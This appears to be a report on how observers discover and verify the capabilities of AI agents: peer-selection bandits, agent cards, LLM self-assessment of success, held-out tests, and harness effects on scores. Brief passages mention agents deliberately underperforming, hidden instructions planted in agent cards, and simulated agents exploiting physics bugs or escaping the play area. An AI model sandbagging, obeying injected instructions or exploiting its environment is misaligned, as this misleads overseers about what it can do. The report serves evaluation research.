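The first term is the expected benefit of consulting the peer, calculated using learned weights $\hat\theta$, and the second is the bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A$ summarises earlier consultations with that peer, so the bonus is large when the agent has seldom consulted it in similar situations. A peer that the agent has often consulted in one kind of situation can therefore still be worth trying in another.

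After each consultation, the agent revises its answer and receives a reward equal to half the sum of its new score and its improvement. On a question marked right or wrong, correcting a wrong answer earns 1, keeping a right one earns 0.5, staying wrong earns 0 and abandoning a right answer loses 0.5. Calculating these rewards requires the correct answers, so MACE has to learn on questions with an answer key.

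The main experiments used two kinds of team. In one, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from two passages. Each copy saw only one of ten passages, eight of which were irrelevant. In the other, GPT-5 worked with three much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on hard mathematics problems from Math500 and science questions from GPQA. The agents learned on half of the questions. The researchers then froze what MACE had learned and tested it on the other half. The table gives the agents' average accuracy on this second half, after the last round of discussion.

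| How agents chose peers | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 26.9% | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| Language model's own choice | 24.3% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| Random | 23.8% | 57.6% | 43.9% |
| Always the same neighbour | 24.7% | 54.2% | 45.2% |

The models that made their own choices saw the same nine numbers and were prompted to balance exploration with exploitation. During the learning phase on HotpotQA, they scored 22.6%, compared with 27.3% for random choice. Describing the numbers in ordinary language didn't help. Without the bonus, MACE's accuracy on the second half of HotpotQA fell from 26.9% to 19.3%, which is also below random choice. The weights learned on HotpotQA also gave the best results on a similar test that MACE had not trained on, at 18.2% compared with 16.2% for random choice.

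The weaker agents got most of the benefit in the mixed teams. On the second half of Math500, GPT-5 finished at 87.8% with MACE and 88.6% with random choice. In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues teamed GPT-5 and GPT-4 with two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. MACE still gave higher accuracy on GPQA than the models' own choices (76.5% compared with 72.2%), but it lost about as much reward along the way as those choices did, because choosing well matters less when all the partners are good.

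MACE's estimates can reflect help a peer has received from others, so they don't measure what each peer can do alone. On the second half of Math500, Mistral solved 6.1% of the problems by itself and 63.4% after three rounds of consultation. Mistral had become useful to consult because it had consulted a better model. Consultation also changed the peers' accuracy on GPQA when the models chose for themselves whom to consult. GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 rounds of the learning phase. Qwen had begun as the most accurate of the three small models, but after one round Mistral was right on 46% of the questions and Qwen on 24%. GPT-5 had stopped trying other peers, so it couldn't take advantage of the change.

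Choi and colleagues also prove a limit on MACE's regret, the total reward an agent loses by not consulting the best peer in every round. On average it is at most

$$2\alpha_T\sqrt{2TNd\log\left(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\right)}+\frac32$$

for $T$ rounds, $N$ peers and $d$ features, where $\lambda$ is a constant and $\alpha_T$ is the weight on the bonus. This grows roughly as $\sqrt T\log T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The greedy observer of the two arithmetic peers, by contrast, has at least a 20% chance of losing 0.1 right answers per round for ever, and its expected regret grows in proportion to $T$.

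The theorem's guarantee is limited in practice, so the measured accuracies are better evidence for MACE. The guarantee assumes that the expected reward is a fixed linear function of the nine numbers, which is doubtful when the peers are also learning whom to consult. It also concerns very long runs. With four agents, 297 rounds, $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha_T=1$, the formula gives a bound of about 551, but an agent can't lose more than 445.5 in that many rounds.

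### Letting a model invent the tests

PCML looks for changes that its vocabulary can express, and MACE chooses among peers for questions someone else has written. Neither would discover that an agent can write sonnets unless a person had thought to include sonnets. In *Automated Capability Discovery* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune have one language model act as a scientist that invents tasks for another model, or for itself. A model also scores the answers, and people who checked the scores largely agreed with them. This method can reveal abilities and weaknesses that nobody had thought to look for.

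Scoring remains a weak point because many invented tasks have no simulator state to inspect. A judge may overstate the subject's ability by accepting a confident wrong answer, or miss a capability by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. If the same model writes the task, answers it and marks it, one misunderstanding can affect all three stages. A task may also have no correct answer, or one that the subject could give without the ability under test.

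Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead when success is rare. Suppose a subject truly solves 5% of a set of hard tasks, and the judge passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge will pass 14.25% of the answers, and two-thirds of those will be wrong. If people check a sample and find the judge's two error rates, the observer can recover the true success rate:

$$\frac{\text{share passed}-\text{share of wrong answers passed}}{\text{share of right answers passed}-\text{share of wrong answers passed}}=\frac{0.1425-0.10}{0.95-0.10}=0.05.$$

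This correction works for the set as a whole but doesn't show which passes were genuine. It also fails if the judge is more lenient on the tasks under study than on the sample, which is likely when the invented tasks keep getting harder. It is safer to use such a system to propose abilities, then test the surprising ones with tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must run or moving a box to the door.

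## Comparing observed abilities with stated ones

Agents and their developers often state what an agent can do, which gives an observer some abilities to test. These statements appear in documentation, in conversation and in profiles that other programs can read. Documentation can describe conditions and exceptions at length. In conversation, an agent can answer a question about a particular job, such as whether it can fix a given bug. Profiles contain less detail, but a program can search thousands of them.

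### What an agent card states

One such profile is the agent card in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one agent hand work to another. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), the protocol assumes that the client, the program handing over the work, can't see the other agent's model, tools or plans. The client usually fetches the card from a fixed address on the agent's website and uses it to decide whether to send the work. The table describes a sample card for version 1.0 of the protocol, which dates from March 2026.

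| Field | Entry in the sample card | Who checks it under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Sample Agent", for testing streamed replies | Nobody |
| Provider and version | "A2A Samples", 1.0.0 | Nobody |
| Interfaces | Three ways to connect, each in two protocol versions | The client, by connecting |
| Capabilities | Streams its replies, sends no push notifications | The client, by using them |
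| Input and output types | Text in, text and task status out | The client, by using them |
| Skills | One, described as "Say hi." | Nobody |
| Signatures | None | The client, if it chooses to |

The entries under "capabilities" describe communication features. They are fairly trustworthy because a false entry soon causes an error. For example, if an agent's card doesn't declare push notifications (messages that report a job's progress), the agent must answer any request for them with a specific error.

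The agent's abilities to do work are listed under "skills". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data formats, describes these as things the agent is "likely to succeed at". Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, and may include example requests. There is no standard field for a success rate, number of trials or test conditions. A developer could put these in the description, but the protocol would not check them.

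A signature on an agent's card shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it, but the client must still decide whether to trust the holder. *Card Signing*, in the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, warns that someone could substitute a card that advertises abilities the real agent lacks. Signatures protect against this substitution, but a developer can still sign a card that was false from the start. In AG2, signing cards and checking signatures are both optional.

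If the observer is itself a language model, a card could change its judgement as well as misinform it. Ghumare cites a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on cards whose descriptions or examples contain hidden instructions for the model reading them.

### Four cases

Suppose a household robot's card lists eight abilities. An observer who watched the robot work, without using the card, found ten abilities, six of which match entries on the card.

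| | Observed | Not observed |
|---|---|---|
| On the card | 6 | 2 |
| Not on the card | 4 | Unknown |

The six abilities in both lists are the best supported, because the observer's evidence and the developer's statement have different weaknesses. The developer knows how the robot works but may exaggerate its abilities to sell it. The observer doesn't have that incentive, but may have mistaken a teammate's help for the robot's own ability.

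The two abilities that the observer didn't find should be judged differently. One is opening jars, which the robot tried 15 times without success, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 18%. The observer can therefore mark the claim as overstated for these jars and this kitchen. The developer may have tested the robot on dry jars with wide lids, so it's worth asking them before rejecting the claim altogether.

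The other is climbing stairs, which the robot never tried because the flat has none. The observer's record has no bearing on this claim, so the verdict should be "stated, untested". The rest of the card offers some guidance, since six of the seven claims that the observer could check held up. If every reliability from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next claim is true is (6 + 1)/(7 + 2), or about 78%. This assumes that the developer was as careful with the claim about stairs as with claims about jobs that most buyers would soon try for themselves.

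The four abilities missing from the card are implicit capabilities that observation revealed. Perhaps the robot can hold a door open, or reach the top shelf by standing on a crate. The owner may welcome the first ability and want to prevent the second, but would not have learned of either from the card alone.

Nobody can count the abilities that are absent from both lists, although ecologists have a method for a similar problem. They estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to the two lists, the method gives a total of

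$$\frac{8\times10}{6}=13.3.$$

The lists contain 12 different abilities between them, so one or two would be missing from both. Removing the jar claim reduces the estimate to less than one. But the method assumes that being on one list makes an ability no more likely to be on the other. Developers and households both tend to concentrate on everyday jobs, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also can't account for abilities that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as playing chess, if the robot can do it but nobody thought of asking.

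The number of matches also depends on wording. If the card lists "tidies rooms" and the observer lists lifting, carrying and putting down separately, these could count as one match, three or none. Before counting matches, the observer should rewrite both lists as outcomes under stated conditions, such as "moves a 10 kg box from the floor to a shelf".

### Agents that predict their own success

A statement about an agent's abilities is more useful if whoever made it knew what the agent could do. Researchers have tested whether language models know this about themselves by asking for the probability of success on a particular task and then checking the result. A model can be badly calibrated, with estimates that are too high or too low overall, or poor at discrimination, which means telling the tasks it will solve from those it won't. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a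 task the model solved received a higher estimate than one it failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, though Claude models showed signs of improvement.

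The researchers then tested whether experience helped. They offered each model nine coding contracts in turn, each of which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, and showed it the results of those it accepted. They chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. They repeated this with 512 sequences of contracts.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and went on making almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. Caution raises profits only if the model can already tell this to some extent. If it accepts 60% of the contracts it can fulfil and 40% of those it can't, it earns 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = $0.10 per offer, whereas turning down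 half of the contracts at random would earn nothing.

No model fully corrected its overconfidence, even after repeated failures. The models made roughly the best decisions they could have if their estimates had been right, so their poor choices came mainly from overconfident estimates.

In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per problem, and estimated their chance of success again after every call. As they worked, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first helped distinguish those problems from the ones they would fail, but it also rose gradually on the problems they failed. Models that reason at length before acting were no better at estimating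 their chances than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model wrote the solution, and other copies estimated the chance that it would work. Some estimated before the work began, some after reviewing the finished code, and some were told to look for bugs first. None of them could run the code.

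| Model | Actual success | Estimate before work | Estimate on review | Estimate after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Discrimination was poor throughout, with scores between 0.51 and 0.64. All three models discriminated slightly better before the work than on ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. The differences are too small to be sure of with 100 problems, but a plausible-looking solution may distract a reviewer from how hard the problem is. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that failed. The bug hunter gave it 25% after noticing that a later part of the program would drop the data the fix had added.

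Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work, and confidence usually fell. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate. The drop was about as large on problems it solved as on those it failed, so it did little to predict failure. This seems to conflict with the rising confidence of the Sonnet models, but the experiments differed in several ways. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an onlooker, using a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion and may have encouraged doubt.

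These results probably exaggerate how overconfident language models are in general, because the problems were so hard. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found that they were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. A card based on a model's own estimates could therefore overstate its rare abilities and understate its routine ones. Newer models may also estimate their own abilities more accurately than the models in these experiments did.

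An observer with a record of past results can correct the overall level of an agent's estimates. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the reviewers' estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex to fit its results, which cut the average gap between estimated and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't improve discrimination. If an agent solved 35% of problems and gave every problem a 35% chance, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help an observer choose which problems to give it.

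*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict, before it answers, whether it will succeed, and notes that this training may change the ability being assessed. Anyone who trains an agent to assess itself should therefore measure its performance again afterwards.

### How honest descriptions go wrong

An accurate card can later become false if the model behind the agent changes or a tool stops working. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that systems which check for updates only periodically often hold stale information and so choose unsuitable agents. The card's version number helps only if the developer changes it whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

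Vague wording causes gaps between stated and observed abilities even on the day a description is published. Google Cloud's reference gives the example of a "Recipe Agent" that "helps users with recipes and cooking". One reader may expect it to adapt a cake recipe for someone with a nut allergy, while another may expect only a list of cakes. If the agent fails to adapt the recipe, they will disagree about whether the description was false.

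Other descriptions leave out conditions that the developer took for granted. An agent that translates well may run out of time when its server is busy, or a robot may lift boxes only when its battery is full. Guo and colleagues want profiles to include such constraints, along with the agent's current load and location. This would help with conditions the developer knows about, but not with ones the developer hasn't noticed, such as a dependence on the colour of the floor.

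Some abilities go unlisted because nobody thought of them. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *COALESCE*, observe that fixed formats such as agent cards may miss subtle skills and those that emerge as systems develop. A developer who lists what an agent was built to do will leave out what users later find it can do.

### Combining statements with track records

A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes how to find an agent's card through company catalogues, public marketplaces or addresses that a developer writes into the client. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so large organisations must build or buy their own index.

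Existing registries mostly verify identity. The registry for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, checks that a publisher controls the relevant GitHub account or web domain. The proposed Agent Name Service would issue agents certificates like those websites use now. These checks make it harder to impersonate a reliable developer, but they don't show that the developer's agent can do the job.

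Guo and colleagues propose going further. In their scheme, an agent publishes a profile, and others check some of its claims through standard tests, trials in an isolated environment or endorsements from other agents. The registry stores measures of credibility beside the claims. It ranks agents by how well their descriptions match a request, and by their credibility, suitability for the context and availability.

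To match descriptions, a language model turns each profile into a list of numbers, so that "path planning" ends up close to "route optimization". This finds relevant agents whose profiles use different words, but it compares only text, so an agent with a well-written profile will be a close match even if it performs badly. Endorsements may not correct this, because several agents can easily make the same overestimate. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the problems before any work began, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

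A simple way to combine a statement with results is to treat the statement as if it were a number of earlier attempts. If the developer claims a success rate $s$, and the observer gives this claim the weight of $m$ attempts, then after $k$ successes in $n$ real attempts the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{ms+k}{m+n}.$$

Suppose the household robot's developer claims a 90% success rate at everything on the card. If the claim has a weight of 10, the estimate for jars after 15 failures is 9/25, or 36%, which is twice the upper limit from the trials alone. With a weight of 2, it is 11%. The observer can choose the weight by checking how well the same developer's earlier claims predicted results. The estimate for stairs stays at 90% whatever the weight, because there have been no attempts. A registry should publish the number of attempts with each estimate, because otherwise this untested claim would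 appear to be the robot's best ability.

A direct test of whether cards match performance would measure the success rate of every listed skill. Bhatt and colleagues provide indirect evidence from agents that compared skills and costs to decide whether to outsource parts of a task. Across 240 tasks, outsourcing cut costs by 20.3% when the agents sometimes chose at random, but by only 1.9% when they always followed the comparison. The agents evidently needed to try options that looked worse in advance, as when choosing peers by trial. However, Bhatt and colleagues blame limitations in the decision rule, so the descriptions may not have been at fault.

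### Reasons to overclaim and underclaim

Developers have a reason to exaggerate their agents' skills, because other programs use the skills list to choose where to send work. Ghumare calls the example requests on a card "closer to product copy than to documentation".

How far a developer gains by exaggerating depends on who pays for failure. Suppose a job earns a fee $f$ if the agent succeeds and costs its developer a penalty $c$ if it fails. Listing an ability with success rate $p$ pays on average if $pf>(1-p)c$, that is, if

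$$p>\frac{c}{f+c}.$$

With no penalty, it pays to list anything the agent ever manages to do. If the penalty equals the fee, it pays to list only what the agent does more than half the time, and if the penalty is nine times the fee, that threshold rises to 90%. A marketplace can therefore make cards more reliable by raising the penalty.

Penalties discourage agents from lying about their abilities but don't correct honest mistakes. If an agent puts its chance of success at 73% when it is really 35%, it will accept a job whose penalty equals the fee, and lose 30% of the fee on average. The contract experiment suggests that some models would learn from such losses and others would keep accepting such jobs.

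Developers and agents may also claim too little. A developer might leave out an agent's skill at finding security flaws because listing it would attract criminals or regulators. A partner in the flat may say she can't lift boxes to avoid the job. If an agent underperforms on purpose, its record could match the limited abilities stated on its card, and comparing the two would not reveal what it can do. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent aiming for a particular low score must know which questions it can answer, so an overconfident agent would tend to score lower than it intended.

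An agent may also leave an ability off its public card for ordinary security reasons. A2A lets an agent offer a longer card to authenticated clients. An observer who has read only the public card should check for the longer one before calling an ability undeclared.

### What statements can add

Despite these faults, statements can cover situations that never arise in an environment. For the robot in the flat without stairs, the only evidence that it can climb them may be a one-line claim from a developer who has tested it on stairs. Statements may also be the only evidence of abilities that are dangerous or expensive to test, such as putting out a kitchen fire.

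Statements can also answer questions that behaviour leaves open. The partner who leaves every heavy box to the robot might explain that she has a bad back, or that she thought the robot liked to do it. She could be lying, but if she has no reason to, the robot will learn more from a short conversation than from another month of watching her.

Even overconfident estimates can be useful for comparison. If an agent gives itself a 95% chance of success at one task and 70% at another, it may still be more likely to succeed at the first even if both figures are far off. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested ranked tasks better than chance. An observer with time for only a few trials could start with the abilities that matter most and that the agent rates lowest.

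## Checking whether findings hold under new conditions

A capability list is a set of predictions. If a robot's list includes "carries boxes of up to 10 kg", the observer expects the robot to carry an unfamiliar box in an unfamiliar flat beside an unfamiliar person. To test such predictions, the observer can set aside some tasks, partners and settings, write the list without them, and then try the agent on them.

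### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose there are 20 candidate abilities and the agent has 14 of them. The observer lists 12, of which 10 are real, so two entries are overstated and four real abilities are missing. Precision is the share of listed abilities that are real, and recall is the share of real abilities that are on the list:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{10}{12}=83\%,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{10}{14}=71\%.$$

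The overall error is 6 out of 20, or 30%. This is the Hamming distance from the CE-CM experiments. Very different lists can have the same error, so this figure does not show that misses outnumber false claims by two to one here.

| List | False claims | Misses | Precision | Recall | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observer's 12 entries | 2 | 4 | 83% | 71% | 30% |
| All 20 candidates | 6 | 0 | 70% | 100% | 30% |
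| Eight entries, all real | 0 | 6 | 100% | 57% | 30% |

Which list is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If each false claim wastes 30 minutes and each miss wastes 10, the three lists waste 100, 180 and 60 minutes, so the short one is best. If the two figures are swapped, as they might be for a list meant to warn of dangerous abilities, the totals are 140, 60 and 180 minutes, and it is best to assume the agent can do everything.

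Testing only the 12 listed abilities would measure the list's precision but not its recall. To find abilities the list missed, the observer also has to test candidates that aren't on it, or a random sample of them if there are too many. Suppose the list omits 200 candidates, the observer tests a random 20, and the agent can do three of them. The agent can then probably do about 30 of the 200, and if 10 of the listed abilities are real, the list's recall is about 25%.

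Both figures are also imprecise when the list is short. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 95% for a precision of 10 out of 12, and from 45% to 88% for a recall of 10 out of 14. These intervals depend on the assumptions that the 20 candidates are a sample of the abilities the observer cares about and that the tests make no mistakes.

### Choosing what to hold out

Suppose an observer has recorded 100 rounds in which a robot tidies five flats with four different people. Holding out 20 rounds at random would be a weak test, because every person and every flat would probably also appear in the other 80. A robot that had memorised where one person leaves her cups would pass. The observer should instead hold out all the rounds with one person, or all the rounds in one flat.

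Changing one condition at a time shows what an ability depends on. If the robot fetches cups in 90% of familiar rounds, 88% in a new flat and 50% with a new partner, the entry should mention the partner. Earlier, swapping partners helped divide credit for a joint result. Here it shows whether the result holds with a different partner. Some abilities fail only when several conditions change together, so the observer also needs a few rounds in which everything is new. Two rounds with each of ten new partners are usually more informative than twenty with one, who may be unusual.

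The observer has to finish the list before looking at the held-out results. If the observer revises an entry after seeing them, those results can no longer test it, and the revised entry needs to be checked with new tasks or partners.

### Playing with strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a large set of tests built around unfamiliar partners. Its example is a company's self-driving cars, which have to drive well whether they are a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or so popular that they mostly meet one another.

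A Melting Pot test combines a "substrate", the physical world and its rules, with a background population of bots. The agents train together in the substrate and first meet the bots in the test, when the agents can no longer learn. In "visitor" tests, the bots outnumber the agents, which must fit in with the bots' conventions. In "resident" tests, the agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots. In a "universalization" test, copies of a single agent fill every place, with no bots.

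Leibo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in each of 21 substrates and tested them in more than 80 scenarios. Some agents learned from their own rewards and others, called prosocial, from the group's average reward. In a version of Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation pays best but is risky if others don't cooperate, two prosocial methods did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. When tested with unfamiliar agents, they scored closer to random play, because they had trained only with cooperators and defectors could exploit them. An observer of the training games could have concluded that the prosocial agents cooperate with willing partners, but would have had no evidence that they do well in groups that include defectors.

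In the universalization test, every player is a copy of the same agent. One method did badly on this test in a substrate where players carry molecules around to keep chemical reactions going, although it did well in training and in the other tests. Some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

Testing agents with unfamiliar partners is informative only if they can do the task with familiar ones. None of the agents learned to cook together in Melting Pot's kitchens, so the new partners did not cause their low scores there. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) includes a single-agent version of its world, which allows a similar check. Agents performed worse in the multi-agent version, which suggests that coordination added difficulty beyond the task itself.

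Melting Pot tests agents with new partners in the same environments they trained in. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes an expanded version, assumes that agents already know the environment, or "substrate". This helps explain how the winner of the later Melting Pot contest could succeed with hand-written policies. That success is evidence that the policies work with new partners in familiar environments, but not that they would work in a new environment.

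### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues published the results of a successor to that contest in December 2025. The 25 teams that submitted final entries had two months to develop language-model agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit and choosing a pub with friends. The organisers then ran the agents with new co-players in 14 held-out scenarios, which had different places, times and numbers of players. They made some of the new co-players uncooperative to check whether the agents would notice that they had nothing to gain from cooperating.

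The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five entries were clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Requirements to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions and discourage antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Several entrants said their agents had done much better during development. They could submit a version every day and see its score, which makes overestimates likely. If a team tries 20 equally good versions and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score will on average be about 0.09 too high. But overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the final scenarios also had different co-players and may have been harder.

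The five highest-rated entries and the baseline then played one another. The table gives their Elo ratings in both rounds.

| Entry | Rating in held-out scenarios | Rating against the other finalists |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

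The first-round leader came last, below the baseline. Three other ways of combining the results put it fourth, still behind the same three agents. Part of this reversal may be chance, since the first-round ratings were very close. The leader was only 24 points ahead of the eventual winner, so it should have done better in about 53% of comparisons. The winner's 128-point lead in the second round corresponds to 68%. Good results with the organisers' bots were therefore a poor guide to results with other strong entries.

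Every agent in the contest used the same small model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and Smith and colleagues caution that language models sometimes failed to produce relevant output. The scores therefore can't show how well today's much stronger models would cooperate.

### Newer models and unfamiliar conventions

More recent models can also fail with partners they don't know. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-player game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by leaving a light on or off, with no penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, with a 5-point penalty. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

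Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. Signalling earns 10 if both players attach the same meaning to the light, but the rules don't assign it a meaning. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way and always guesses, signalling averages zero points. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for the cat, so signalling worked between two copies of it. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini turned the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 interpreted "on" as the natural signal for a dog. An observer who had watched Gemini play only with itself would have overestimated its ability to communicate.

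Playing with a copy isn't always easier. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It turned the light on regardless of the animal, so the light gave Bob no information. Stronger models weren't reliably better at this game. The small Qwen3-14B chose the safe option, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

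However, when both players received a written statement of general principles for coordinating, the models consistently made the safe choice, removing the wall and earning 5 points. A list of the models' abilities based only on the original prompt would have missed this one.

### The software around the agent

In Concordia, entrants supplied only the software around the shared model, such as its memory and the steps it followed before acting, so apart from chance, differences between entries came from that software. A larger effect of such software appeared in September 2026 in a test with only one agent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses, the programs that pass information between a model and the game.

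The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize published scores for both on the same day.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
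| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as large when the setting is the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The harness also changes what an observer would conclude about effort, which seems to matter a great deal on the Standard harness and hardly at all on the adapter.

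The results show that an observed ability belongs to an agent together with its tools and surrounding software. An observer who saw only the Standard runs would have concluded that Astra couldn't play many of the games, though it could play nearly all of them when it had a better way to keep track of where it was. Someone who saw only the adapter runs would overestimate what Astra can do in a product without those features. This was not a multi-agent test, so the scores are not evidence about teamwork.

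ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the software its developer intended. Mixing the two scores makes comparisons misleading. According to TNW, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had claimed a threefold gain for Sol from retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations.

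In a shared environment, the observer should record each agent's harness along with its partners and tools. If two agents run on different harnesses, the observer should swap them if possible, which would show how much of the difference in the agents' behavior is due to the agents themselves.

### Abilities that appeared late

A correct list of what an agent can do can also go out of date if the agent is still learning. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite, and neither team was rewarded for touching objects. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare while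 the seekers couldn't move.

At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together and locking them in place to make shelters. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in with ramps. Ten million games after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

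The researchers expected this to be the last strategy. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

Roughly 270 million games passed between the agents locking the ramps and riding the boxes. An observer who stopped at 200 million games would have seen no new strategy for the last 90 million, and might reasonably have considered the list of strategies complete. A long period without new behaviour is weak evidence that an agent has stopped learning.

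The agents' behavior depended on pressure from the other team as well as on time. The seekers had ramps from the start but little reason to use them until the hiders built shelters. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar states. They moved boxes often when the reward was based only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it included more detail.

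Even after training, the abilities an agent shows depend on its opponents. A seeker that has learned to ride boxes does not need to ride them against hiders who only run. To find such abilities, the observer has to test the agent against opponents strong enough to defeat its simpler strategies. The observer should also record in the list which version of the agent they tested, and repeat the tests after further training.

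Baker and colleagues then checked whether skills from hide-and-seek carried over to five new tasks in the same simulator. They replaced the last part of each trained network and, in four of the tasks, let the agent continue learning. In the fifth, which tested whether the agent could keep count of hidden boxes, they trained only a new output on top of the frozen network. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks than agents trained from scratch or by exploration. They did slightly worse on the counting task than the agents trained by exploration.

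The last task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had already learned to build shelters, but they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and ended up equally good at it. It is therefore much safer to record that an agent "builds a shelter around itself in hide-and-seek" than that it "builds shelters". The test couldn't show how well the original agents would have done, because replacing part of the network may have removed some of what they knew.

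### From the simulator to the world

Agents could ride boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box could grip it, push itself, and take the box with it. A person who tried this in a real room would not move. Other agents in the project escaped from the play area or exploited small errors in the simulated physics. Like the cheating METR found in its software tests, these are real abilities in one environment, and the list should name that environment.

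The observer can find such entries before moving to the real world by changing the simulator. If the seekers lose their advantage when pushing requires contact with the ground, the entry depends on the flaw. Finding less obvious errors requires varying the physics over a plausible range. Suppose a simulated robot carries plates safely 95% of the time with standard friction, but only 40% when the plates are more slippery. The observer should then test the real robot with wet plates before letting it clear the table.

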